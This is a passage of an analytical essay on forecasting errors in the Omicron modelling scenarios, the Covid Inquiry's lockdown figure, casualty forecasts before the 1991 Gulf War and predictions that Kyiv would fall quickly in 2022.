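Nelson was partly right about severity. The London School assumed that Omicron was intrinsically as severe as the previous variant, Delta. But Warwick had tried values down to 10% of Delta's severity, and the chairs of SPI-M-O (2021) noted in a further statement on 19 December that the published table already used Warwick's runs at 20% to 50%. Even at 20%, Warwick's model gave 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day at the peak. In that statement, the chairs also advised against relying on the precise numbers, and said that conclusions about relative differences were more robust where the models agreed. Anyone following that advice would have used the table to compare Plan B with Step 2 and ignored the 6,000 figure.

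The modellers also declined to say which outcomes were likely. Six members of the committee, including Medley, explained in The Spectator Australia's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that nobody could tell, because South Africa had too few patients without previous infection or vaccination to reveal Omicron's true severity. In March 2022, Medley told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the modellers were also unsure what ministers would do and how the public would react. He said that with more time, they could have asked experts to put probabilities on the biology. On the behaviour of ministers and the public, he compared the modellers to a firm selling a savings plan, which shows customers what they will get at various interest rates but is not allowed to tell them which rate to expect.

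The comparison works for policy, since ministers know better than modellers what ministers will do. It is much less persuasive for biology and public behaviour. A minister who gets a range of 600 to 6,000, with no indication of where in it the true figure probably lies, has to guess, and the people who built the model could guess better. Medley told the MPs that the worst thing for him would be the government asking "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" An adviser who fears that question will make sure the top of the range is high enough, but has less reason to make sure the bottom is low enough, which is where this range failed.

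Streicher and colleagues reject the defence entirely. In their view, a scenario becomes a forecast once its conditions are met, and since ministers kept Plan B, the modellers should answer for the result. But one condition was not met, because both teams had assumed that people would not become more cautious of their own accord, and people did.

That probably doesn't excuse the miss. SPI-M-O labelled the scenario "Plan B taken forward for several weeks", and a minister reading that would want to know what would happen under Plan B, including the effects of how the public responded. Modellers elsewhere had tried to include this response. Danish groups assumed that people would take more care as hospital admissions rose, and Meyer-Rath, Hounsell, Pulliam and colleagues, in *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning*, describe adding people's responses to rising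 mortality. Medley told MPs that his committee had not done so and that "maybe that is an error". He also made the fair point that behaviour is hard to model. He said that in July 2021 a flood of phone alerts telling people to isolate had cut transmission faster than any lockdown, but the change had barely shown up in the data on people's movements.

### Why nobody could see the peak

The Warwick modellers later reviewed their own work. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron*, start with the simplest kind of epidemic model, in which the highest number of daily admissions is

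N × μ × S₀ × g(r, ρ).

Here N is the population, μ the share of infections that lead to hospital, S₀ the share of people susceptible at the start, r the daily growth rate and ρ the average infectious period. The function g gives the fraction of those susceptible people who catch the virus on the worst day. Early case counts give quite a good estimate of r, but almost no information about the rest.

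If the infectious period is seven days and half the population is susceptible, a growth rate (r) of 0.4, as in early December, leads to 4.4% of the whole population catching the virus on the peak day. An r of 0.2 leads to 1.9%. Growth fell by about half around 13 December, in all seven health regions of England at once. Omicron was also about half as likely as Delta to put an infected person in hospital (49%, with an interval of 34% to 64%). Together, slower growth and lower severity would cut peak admissions to about a fifth of what the early data implied, although neither was implausible on its own.

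The government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) answered critics badly. Officials argued that if Omicron were half as severe, admissions would rise just as fast, only two days later, because infections doubled every two days. That is true while the wave is growing, but at the peak infections stop doubling, so half the severity means half the admissions. Officials also said that a scenario's confidence interval "captures any and all uncertainty", but it cannot capture structural uncertainty, such as whether the model leaves out people's response to fear.

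Keeling and Dyson then tested how early the peak could have been predicted. They generated artificial epidemics with known properties and fitted the model to the first part of each. Until close to the peak, the fits recovered only the growth rate. The projections depended heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. One reasonable set gave a typical peak 2.3 times too high, and another gave one at about half the true level. When they refitted their full model to the real Omicron wave, most projections matched the true peak only once the fit included data up to 11 January. They concluded that predicting the peak in early December was impractical.

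Keeling and Dyson regard the change in behaviour as arguably the most important cause of the overestimate, ahead of lower severity, slightly shorter infections and a booster campaign that went from about 286,000 doses a day in November to more than 850,000. Without the extra caution, their final version of the model still produces a peak of about 27,000 admissions a day. This result deserves some scepticism, because it comes from the same kind of model that produced the overestimate. They also cannot separate the effect of fear of Omicron from the effects of the Christmas holidays and Plan B. If Plan B caused much of the change in behaviour, the modellers had underestimated the effect of the policy they were describing.

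Streicher and colleagues think a cruder method would have done better. Streicher took the peak in deaths in Gauteng, South Africa's most populous province, multiplied it by 2.4 to allow mainly for unrecorded deaths, and scaled it up. On 19 December this gave a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the UK, or 295 for England, about 50% more than actually occurred. Their simplest check was to divide the deaths in SPI-M-O's ranges by the admissions. At the top of the ranges, 6,000 deaths for 10,000 admissions implies that 60% of hospital patients die. In earlier English waves the figure had been 43%, then 32%, then 16%. SPI-M-O had warned that its ranges did not describe any single scenario, so dividing one by the other is a little unfair, but even the bottom of the ranges gives 20%, compared with an actual figure of about 10%.

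One good estimate, reported by the people who made it, does not show that their method is reliable. SPI-M-O set South Africa's experience aside because South Africans are younger than the British and many had recently had Delta. Even so, a rough estimate from Gauteng was worth having alongside the two British models, because it did not depend on the assumption about behaviour that they shared.

Earlier projections could also be compared with what had happened. In July 2021, before the government lifted most restrictions, SAGE thought that cases would "almost certainly remain extremely high" all summer. They peaked at about 45,000 a day and settled near 30,000. SAGE's range for daily admissions, 100 to 10,000, contained the eventual peak of about 1,000 but was too wide to plan with. Joel Hellewell, one of Streicher's co-authors and a member of the London School's modelling team, wrote in November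 2021 that modellers kept deploying "essentially unverified models again and again". A month later, ministers had no published verification they could use to decide how much to discount the Omicron scenarios.

### What ministers decided

SAGE advised that stricter measures would have to come "very soon" and that waiting until the new year would greatly weaken them, according to The Independent's *Boris Johnson accused of ‘dither’ after delaying Covid restrictions*. The Cabinet met on 20 December. The political journalist Katy Balls reported that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, made the case for restrictions without quite calling for them. Several ministers wanted clearer data first. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, feared the economic damage, and Reaction's *Lockdown to curb spread of Omicron ruled out for today* adds that some of his colleagues doubted whether the modelling was valid.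 PoliticsHome's *No New Covid Restrictions After Marathon Cabinet Meeting* quotes the prime minister, Boris Johnson, calling the arguments "very, very finely balanced". He then announced that there was not enough evidence for tougher measures before Christmas, given the uncertainty about severity, hospital admissions and boosters, according to The Caterer's *No further Covid restrictions for England before Christmas, prime minister confirms*.

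Ministers relied on the models enough to prepare for a large wave, but not enough to close pubs. Medley pointed out to MPs that the government had sped up the booster programme and put hospitals on standby, and he inferred that ministers had understood that the scenarios were not predictions.

Whether they were right at the time is less clear than the 202 deaths suggest. Either decision was defensible, and the good outcome was partly luck. The chairs of SPI-M-O had warned that Christmas would disrupt the data, so waiting might not bring better evidence. Some evidence did come within days. On 23 December SAGE saw a South African analysis that put the risk of hospital admission at 20% of Delta's, and a British one from Imperial College that put it at 65% to 89%. The British estimate would have given little reassurance. The Covid Inquiry later judged that the governments had taken a risk, and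 that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. The costs of restrictions were no clearer than in 2020 because, as the Institute for Government complained, nobody had modelled them at any point in the pandemic.

### How an estimate became an established fact

In the Omicron case, the caveats appeared next to the numbers, but the Covid Inquiry's summary gave the Inquiry's best-known figure without its caveats. The Inquiry's November 2025 report on decision-making by the UK's four governments found that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier.

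Knock and colleagues, using Imperial's modelling, estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%. Ferguson gave this result to the Inquiry in evidence, and the Inquiry subtracted the modelled number of deaths from the actual number to get its figure of about 23,000. Its 800-page report called this an estimate of what an earlier lockdown "could have" achieved, but the executive summary said that "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%". The even shorter *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used the phrase "Modelling shows". Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, said "the evidence suggests" in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the day of publication.

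Most of the certainty about the 23,000 deaths had already entered in the Inquiry's executive summary, which is the part that busy people read, and journalists did not all add to it. The Irish Times' headline for *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) was that an earlier lockdown "may have saved" 23,000 lives, which is closer to the main report than the Inquiry's own summary was. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, paired "Modelling shows" with "could have prevented". Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, a report for the British Medical Association, used "could" in the headline but "would" in the first sentence. Garden Court North Chambers went furthest in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown* (2025), writing that delay "led to 23,000 avoidable deaths" without indicating that the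 figure came from a model.

On 19 February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry about the summary. Its head, Ed Humpherson, said that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence that anyone could have in the 48%. He also said that the summary misdescribed the scenario that had been modelled. It attributed the whole saving to an earlier mandatory lockdown, but Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March forward by a week. In the model, people start to keep apart on about 9 March and the lockdown follows on the 16th. A lockdown on 16 March with nothing before it would probably have saved fewer lives.

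How many fewer deaths there would have been depends on how much the voluntary measures achieved, which is disputed. Streicher and colleagues fitted a newer model to London's recorded cases up to 20 March 2020 and found that the epidemic there was probably shrinking before the lockdown began. This is weak evidence on its own because testing was so patchy that month, but they cite other analyses that agree, including Knock and colleagues' paper. If they are right, a good part of the 48% reduction may be due to the extra week of voluntary caution.

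In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive", said that the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries, and promised to publish his letter alongside the report. He conceded less on the second criticism. He noted that the academic paper had not made its assumption clear, as the regulator also accepted, and maintained that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position" because the main report had already explained that modelling is uncertain. This misses the point, because readers warned about uncertainty learn that 23,000 might be too high or too low, but not that it is the answer to a different question from the one in the sentence.

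Humpherson stressed that he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdowns. Hallett had based her finding on the consensus of the evidence as a whole and used the model to illustrate it. The corrected version arguably fits another of her findings better, that the lockdown might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner.

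### Public trust

Hallett also criticised ministers for repeating that they were "following the science". She found that the phrase gave people the false impression that scientists' advice alone determined the decisions. Some of the scientists suffered appalling abuse and threats. This abuse shows how a hostile minority behaved, but surveys are a better guide to how everyone else responded.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks US adults how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" rose from 76% in 2016 to 86% in January 2019 and 87% in April 2020, then fell to 73% by October 2023. A year later it was 76%, which was 11 points below the April 2020 level but the same as in 2016. In 2024 nearly nine in ten Democrats still had confidence in scientists, compared with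 about two thirds of Republicans. The gap between the parties had been much smaller in April 2020. Supporters of both had lived through the same missed projections, so the wider gap suggests that politics reduced confidence more than the models' errors did. These findings are from the US and may not apply to Britain.

Experiments can isolate the effect of the projections themselves. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments run in 2020 with more than 6,000 Americans. The experiments varied what people read about COVID-19 science, including who criticised it and how much uncertainty the account conveyed. Criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans. Stressing the uncertainty in projections lowered trust in some contexts, and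 playing it down could raise support in the short term. But when people learned that the projections had later changed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust ended up lower. An institution that writes "established" may therefore benefit until somebody corrects it. Such experiments record reactions within minutes, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts.

In *Revenge of the experts*, Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2021) examined whether epidemics affect trust in science for decades. They combined a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with records of epidemics since 1970 to compare people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when political attitudes tend to form, with those who had not. Those who had lived through one thought no less of science as an endeavour, but they had less trust in scientists and in the benefits of their work. This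 loss of trust was mainly among people with little education in science. People with more exposure to epidemics at that age also had more negative views of vaccines, and their children were less likely to be vaccinated. All the epidemics in the data came before COVID-19, and most were far smaller, so the pandemic's effect may differ in size. The study also does not show whether poor forecasts, bad policy or the experience of disease itself caused the loss of trust.

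## Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

The officials who misread the Omicron scenarios believed that the models were informative, but an American general in the Second World War kept asking for weather forecasts that he believed were worthless. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who served as a weather officer, described this in an essay for Michael Szenberg's collection *Eminent Economists*, which Syll (2014) quotes in *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time*. Some of Arrow's colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. Statisticians in the unit found the forecasts no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop. As Arrow remembered the reply, "the Commanding General is well aware that the forecasts are no good", but he needed them for planning.

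The reference entry *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph* adds that the unit was predicting the number of rainy days in combat areas, that the statisticians compared its forecasts with a simple rule based on past weather, and that the reply took six months. The general was using the forecasts without trusting them because people ordering fuel and people scheduling raids need to assume the same weather. But the average for past years would have given them a common figure just as well, without being mistaken for special knowledge.

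In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that the demand for predictions will always exceed the ability to make them, and that the habit of relying on them is especially ingrained in the US Defense Department. He is writing mainly about long-term forecasts. In the autumn of 1990, everybody wanted a prediction of how many Americans would die if the United States went to war with Iraq.

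### The forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and an American-led coalition began to assemble in Saudi Arabia. In early September, U.S. News & World Report published an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*, the press traced the estimate to Defense Department computer models. The estimate shocked the public, and outside analysts soon offered their own.

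Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who ran a military research firm, testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 13 December and published a book in January. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* sets out the book's five scenarios. The political scientists Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer and the military analyst Joshua Epstein also made forecasts. The Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* reported that the Center for Defense Information, a private group whose spokesman opposed the war at first, had estimated the losses that a march on Baghdad would bring. Army personnel planners made their own forecast. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), a monograph by an Army major at the service's staff college, examines it.

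| Forecaster | Method | Campaign assumed | US losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupuy, "Colorado Springs" | Attrition model built on past battles | Bombing alone | 380–630 casualties |
| Dupuy, "Siege" | Same | Bombing and border raids, then a ground attack | 2,422–6,809 casualties, including 564–1,339 dead |
| Dupuy, "Bulldozer" | Same | Frontal assault on Kuwait, 10–20 days | 10,190–11,290 casualties, including 1,858–2,068 dead |
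| Posen | Loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | Air offensive, then a frontal attack of about 20 days | 4,000 casualties, including 1,000 dead; 10,000 casualties at worst |
| Epstein | Computer model of attrition | Air campaign, then a ground attack of 15–21 days | 3,000–16,000 casualties, including 1,049–4,136 dead |
| Mearsheimer | Judgement of the two armies' quality | Armoured breakthrough, victory within a week | Fewer than 1,000 dead |
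| Army planners | Planning tables and wargames | First five days of ground combat | 20,000 casualties |
| Center for Defense Information | Not reported | Twelve-week drive to Baghdad | At least 10,000 dead |

(Casualties here are the killed and wounded together. Dupuy's other two scenarios were flanking attacks, with losses between those of "Siege" and "Bulldozer".)

The war began on 17 January 1991 with 38 days of bombing, followed by a ground campaign of four days and four hours. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* gives the official count as 148 Americans killed and 467 wounded in action.

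The Center for Defense Information's forecast of 10,000 deaths cannot be compared with the actual 148, because it assumed a march on Baghdad that never happened. The actual total of 615 casualties falls within Dupuy's range for bombing alone, but this does not count as a success because there was also a ground war. Forecasts of a ground campaign to free Kuwait are fairer comparisons. Posen's lower figure and Epstein's best case were each about seven times the actual number of deaths, and the bottom of Dupuy's "Siege" range was nearly four times that number. Mearsheimer's forecast was correct, but it was broad enough that it would also have been correct if 900 had died. The Army's forecast covered about as many days as the ground campaign lasted, and was more than 38 times Anderson's figure of 519 American losses in that campaign.

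### How an attrition model turns soldiers into losses

The simplest attrition model is a table of daily loss rates, such as the one Anderson reproduces from a 1987 Army manual. A staff officer picks a type of operation and multiplies the unit's strength by the percentage listed for it. In this table, a division attacking a fortified zone loses 6.3% of its soldiers in battle on the first day and 3.2% each day after that. Against an ordinary defended position, it loses 3.8% and then 1.9%.

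A division of 16,000 would therefore lose about 1,000 soldiers on its first day against a fortified zone and about 2,800 over five days. Seven such divisions would lose just under 20,000. That is very close to the Army's forecast, although the planners may have calculated it differently.

This calculation does not account for how well the enemy fights, and its table has no rate for an enemy that surrenders immediately. The lowest rate for a division in contact with the enemy is 0.7% a day, which applies, for instance, when neither side is attacking. Even at that rate, seven divisions would lose more than 3,000 soldiers in four days, six times Anderson's count for the actual ground campaign.

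Dupuy's model represented both sides. In outline, models of this kind work as follows.

1. Count each side's troops and weapons, and score the weapons by firepower.
2. Adjust the scores for terrain and posture, so that a dug-in defender counts for more than one in the open.
3. Adjust them again for fighting quality, meaning such things as leadership, morale, training and supply. Dupuy's firm estimated these effects from historical records, including a database of 752 engagements between divisions.
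4. Use the ratio of the two totals to estimate who wins, how fast the attacker advances and what each side loses in a day. Then subtract the losses and repeat.

The firm combined its data with equations named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester. In their best-known form, with A attackers and D defenders,

dA/dt = −pD and dD/dt = −qA,

where p is the number of attackers that each defender puts out of action per day, and q is the number of defenders that each attacker does. If the attack continues until no defenders are left, and the attackers lose only a small share of their force, their losses are roughly

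pD² / (2qA).

Because D is squared, overestimating the number of defenders greatly inflates the attackers' predicted losses. Dupuy relied on public reports of 480,000 Iraqis facing 435,000 coalition troops. A later study for the US Air Force found that only about 336,000 Iraqis were in and near Kuwait in January, and that desertion and bombing had left 200,000 to 220,000 to face about 540,000 coalition troops by the time of the ground attack. Putting 210,000 and 540,000 into the formula cuts the attackers' predicted losses to less than a sixth of what Dupuy's figures give, even if every soldier fights equally well in both cases. Dupuy's real model was more complicated, so this is only a rough guide to how much the troop numbers mattered.

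The other large error was in p. If defenders barely shoot, p is close to zero and so are the attackers' losses, regardless of the terrain or the number of defenders.

### An enemy who did not fight

American commanders mostly attributed the weak Iraqi resistance to the bombing. Thomas Kelly, operations chief for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at the end of the war that they had not known how effective it would be. In his own post-mortem in March 1991, Dupuy attributed his overestimate partly to underrating the bombing, and also to the Iraqis being surprised and the coalition's superior fighting quality. *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995) argues that the Iraqis had little intention of fighting and that their will was substantially broken before the bombing began. Many soldiers had gone home on leave before the war and never come back.

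The disagreement affects how much we should blame the forecasters. If the bombing broke the Iraqi army, they needed to foresee a 38-day air campaign, which none of them did. If Mueller is right, the army was already weak before the bombing, but this would have been hard to discover because Washington had banned reconnaissance flights over Iraq and occupied Kuwait before the war, for fear of starting it early. An army's morale is also hard to judge from a distance. In 2022, many forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine's will to fight, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

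Epstein's defence was that the Iraqis had not resisted. "My model is a model of war," he told the Los Angeles Times, and it did not apply to a war that never happened. He was right about the model, because its scenario assumed that the Iraqis would resist.

It is much less convincing as a defence of the number. Epstein had presented 1,049 deaths as a best case, and a best case ought to include the enemy's collapse. A member of Congress deciding whether to go to war needed to know how many Americans would probably die, which depended on how likely the Iraqis were to fight. Epstein's range of 1,049 to 4,136 covered different outcomes of a battle but not the chance that the Iraqis would barely fight. Dupuy's stated margin of plus or minus 50% also left out this structural uncertainty.

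Dupuy wrote in his book that air power alone might destroy the Iraqi army's effectiveness, and after the bombing began he said publicly that his casualty estimates were probably too high. The Army's planners were still forecasting 20,000 casualties in mid-February, about a month into the bombing.

### Was Dupuy's model better?

The Dupuy Institute is the successor to Dupuy's firm, so it is evaluating its founder's work. It admits that his casualty estimates were too high and that Mearsheimer, who used no combat model, came closest. But it also praises Dupuy for coming close to the war's total length of 42 days and for recommending a plan much like the one the coalition followed. His accuracy on duration is less impressive because his statements about it varied widely. In Anderson's account, he told the House committee that the war was unlikely to last more than ten days, while the assumption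 in the book was 30 to 42.

Anderson, who has no stake in the institute, judges Dupuy's method more favourably than the institute does, and argues that it would have served the Army better than the Army's own. He reports that Dupuy told Congress to expect no more than 2,000 casualties, with fewer than 500 killed, then refined the estimate in the book and raised it to 3,337. The estimate of 2,000 was about three times the true total and the revised one more than five times, but both were far closer than the Army's.

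Anderson's most striking comparison is much weaker because it uses an estimate made after the war, not a forecast. Dupuy reworked his estimate for a five-day ground campaign and got 540 casualties, within about 4% of the 519 that Anderson uses as the actual figure, but by then he knew how long the campaign had lasted and how it had gone. The Dupuy Institute gives a different revised total, 496, from the same post-mortem, and says that nobody can assess it because Dupuy did not publish the details. Anderson also relies heavily on that post-mortem and on a book by the institute's director, so his check is less independent than it looks.

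One war could not settle which method was best, and large wars are rare, so modellers have few chances to compare their forecasts with results. The Dupuy Institute reports that the models' poor performance, especially the Defense Department's, added to a debate among military analysts about whether combat models had any sound basis. Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, called this the "base of sand" problem.

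### What officials and Congress did with the numbers

The forecasts most clearly influenced preparations. Planning for replacement troops drew on an Army document that anticipated about 40,000 losses. In December, medical staff reportedly told the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 dead. Anderson reports that the Army Reserve used the published casualty estimates to prepare 10,000 hospital beds, calling up all or part of its 24 augmentation hospitals. The press learned that the military had ordered 16,000 body bags.

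Anderson thinks that these preparations put the mission at some risk by taking resources from combat units, but this is hard to reconcile with the coalition winning the ground war in 100 hours. He also cites the contracts that the services cancelled afterwards, worth $111 million for Army supplies and $212 million for Navy fuel, but the shortness of the war could explain the cancellations as easily as the casualty forecasts could. Preparing for 20,000 casualties was reasonable even for a planner who expected far fewer, because the Iraqis might have used chemical weapons and, as with intensive-care beds in an epidemic, running short would have been far worse than leaving some capacity idle.

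The forecasts may also have changed the plan of attack. The Dupuy Institute thinks that the early official estimates assumed a frontal assault by a single Army corps and a Marine force, and that fear of the losses was one reason President George H. W. Bush approved a flanking attack with two corps instead. If so, the low death toll cannot show whether those estimates were accurate, just as the UK's death toll could not show whether Imperial's forecast of 510,000 deaths was. The evidence is thin, however. A Pentagon wargame in August allegedly led to major changes in the plan, but the institute concedes that only circumstantial evidence connects the game to the published estimate. The Army was also still forecasting 20,000 casualties in February, long after the plan had changed, so the change cannot explain why that forecast was too high.

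Mueller notes that Washington also set an explicit limit on the American casualties it would tolerate, equivalent to about 9,000. That figure is within the range of the public forecasts, but it could just as well have come from a political judgement about what voters would accept.

There is even less evidence that forecasts influenced the vote on war. Congress authorised the use of force on 12 January 1991, and the Senate vote was only 52 to 47, so a small effect could have mattered. By then, the defence consultant Edward Luttwak had warned Congress that thousands would die, and Dupuy had testified that fewer than 500 would. Dupuy's book came out the day after the vote and Mearsheimer's article three days after it, too late to affect it. An anonymous retired general complained that everybody wanted a number so that they could prove somebody else wrong. With so many estimates available, members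 on either side could cite one that suited them, and *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* lists helping to sell an idea among the uses of an unvalidated model. A majority voted for war after months of headlines about thousands of American casualties, so they either discounted the forecasts or thought that liberating Kuwait justified the losses.

Mueller argues that overestimating the Iraqis also led the coalition to do a great deal of bombing that was almost certainly militarily unnecessary, including attacks on Iraq's electrical system that contributed to civilian deaths after the war. But it also led the coalition to assemble such an overwhelming force that, in his view, it could rout the Iraqi army without killing many of its soldiers.

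## Forecasts that Kyiv would fall within days, 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many experts expected the defenders to collapse, and some expected it to happen within days. Six weeks later the Russian army had retreated from Kyiv. Most forecasters had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War, when they expected the defending army to fight much harder than it did.

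### One right prediction and one wrong one

The American government correctly predicted that Russia would invade. Its intelligence agencies had seen signs of a coming attack since late 2021. WHYY's *U.S. ramps up Ukraine warning, says Russia may invade in days* (2022) reports that on 11 February the White House told Americans in Ukraine to leave within 48 hours. Russia attacked thirteen days later.

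Officials, think tanks and the press predicted that Ukraine would lose quickly. The military historians Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, collected 181 publications on the two armies and quote many examples. On 17 November 2021, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which later published Cohen and O'Brien's study, wrote that Russian forces would probably "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours". On 9 December, an expert told the New York Times that Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east "within the first 30–40 minutes". The Economist was a little more cautious, writing on 29 January 2022 that Russia could perhaps drive to Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003, which took about three weeks.

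Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the best-known estimate in closed briefings to Congress on 2 and 3 February. Fox News' *Gen Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* cites several congressional sources for the 72-hour estimate and for a toll of 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers. Al Bawaba's *Possible Ukraine War Numbers Top US General Predictions* (2022) reproduces a tweet that gave the toll as a range for each side, 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russians. If the tweet was accurate, Congress heard about considerable uncertainty that most of the public did not. Neither outlet gave a probability that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours.

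"Could fall" is a weak claim, since even a 10% chance would make it true. But at a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King recalled being told "explicitly" that Kyiv "would fall in 3 days". Either the briefers were more definite in private than the leaks suggested, or King had mistaken a possibility for a forecast, as some readers of the Omicron scenarios did.

### What the estimates rested on

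The basis for the 72-hour estimate by Milley's staff is not public. American intelligence had reportedly concluded by October 2021 that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in that time, so the figure may have come from Russia's own estimate.

The public forecasts were mostly expert judgement based on force counts. Nobody published equations like those in the attrition models of 1990. Cohen and O'Brien sort the evidence analysts used into numbers, quality, doctrine, combat experience, and politics and society, and they found that analysts rarely explained how they had combined it. Outsiders therefore could not check how much Russia's experience in Syria, for example, had contributed to a forecast.

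The numbers favoured Russia, but by how much depended on what one counted. These figures all come from Cohen and O'Brien's report:

| What is counted | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 |
| Active troops, whole country | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Ground battalions | over 120 | 50–60 | at least 2 |
| Russian troops at the border, Ukraine's whole army | 175,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 |
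| Russian strike force, Ukraine's whole army | at most 100,000 | 150,000 | at most 0.7 |

An old rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. Russia met that ratio if one counts everyone in uniform, but not if one counts only the troops it had sent to the border. The historian Hew Strachan, in his foreword to the report, calls the rule profoundly misleading, but he agrees that 175,000 soldiers were too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. So even a crude count of the soldiers who were going to fight should have raised doubts.

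The 3-to-1 rule would not have predicted the outcome at Kyiv, though. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the east and left the north thinly defended, where Russian troops reportedly outnumbered them by about 12 to 1 at first. Strachan's claim that Russia never achieved a local advantage of 3 to 1 therefore looks wrong for the area that mattered most. An analyst who had known the true ratio north of Kyiv would have been even more confident that the city would fall.

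Analysts also assumed that the Russian army had improved enormously since its clumsy invasion of Georgia in 2008. They had some evidence, including new aircraft, large exercises and about 9,000 sorties over Syria. But the exercises were largely scripted, Russian pilots had little practice against hostile air defences, and few Russian ground troops had fought in Syria.

Wargames are a less certain influence. In 2017 the RAND Corporation ran tabletop exercises on a Russian attack on the Baltic states, with about 27 Russian battalions against 12 lighter NATO ones. According to the political scientist Peter Rutland's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), RAND predicted that Russia would overrun the region in 36 to 60 hours. Ukraine was a very different opponent, with a large army already in place and eight years of fighting behind it.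 *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023) warns against applying the results to Ukraine, but leaves open whether anyone did. The exercises may have made a three-day defeat easier to imagine, but nobody has shown that the three-day forecast came from them.

Such counts leave out morale, leadership, supply and corruption. Analysts discussed corruption, but mostly Ukraine's, and they generally did not question Russian logistics. They also neglected some things that were easy to count. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled its number of artillery battalions and had the largest artillery force in Europe after Russia's. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that considered a war from Ukraine's side. British officers who trained Ukrainian troops wrote reports on what they saw, but Strachan says officials filed these under "defense engagement"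 and never passed them to the people assessing the balance of forces.

### Were the analysts too certain?

Cohen and O'Brien accept that some error was inevitable but object to the forecasters' certainty, which they attribute partly to the small size of the field. Between 10 and 20 experts dominated it, most of them Russia specialists at think tanks who cited and approved of one another's work. Some of the more hopeful commentators were soldiers who had trained Ukrainians, and the specialists paid them little attention.

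Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. She denies that specialists agreed on a quick Russian victory. She argues that many of them had warned since 2014 against exaggerating Russia's strength, while politicians and pundits preferred the image of Vladimir Putin as a master strategist. She quotes the American analyst Michael Kofman, who wrote before the invasion that "beyond the initial move it is difficult to predict how it might end".

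Cohen and O'Brien quote Kofman too, though not by name. In January 2022 he wrote that the question was not what Russia could do militarily in Ukraine, "since the answer is almost anything". The two remarks are compatible, because Kofman did not doubt that Russia would succeed militarily, only that it could turn that success into lasting political gains. Many forecasts combined confidence about the opening battles with doubts about the occupation, which probably explains much of the dispute. Renz treats the doubts as caution, while Cohen and O'Brien treat the confidence as error. Cohen and O'Brien have the better case on whether Kyiv would fall in days, since that was a question about the opening battles. Their case would be stronger if they had counted how many of their 181 publications predicted a quick defeat, instead of relying mainly on quotations.

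Renz replies more broadly that wars are inherently unpredictable because they depend on chance and on the choices of two opponents. Poor morale did not stop Russia in Crimea or Syria, but it mattered a great deal in Ukraine. Rutland reports a similar view from the political scientist Paul Poast, who thinks the failure was nothing unusual. Unpredictability is a good excuse for being wrong but not for having been confident, because, as Cohen and O'Brien point out, anyone who believed that war was unpredictable should have moderated their estimates beforehand.

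Some analysts say the forecasts were almost right. On the first day, Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, less than ten kilometres from Kyiv, and the defenders held them off until the next day. A faster capture might have let Russian columns rush into the city and topple the government. Cohen and O'Brien answer that those columns would have had to fight through a large, hostile city full of armed civilians. Nobody can settle this, but if Kyiv's survival was a close call, a sensible forecast would have put the chance of its fall nearer to 50% than to certainty.

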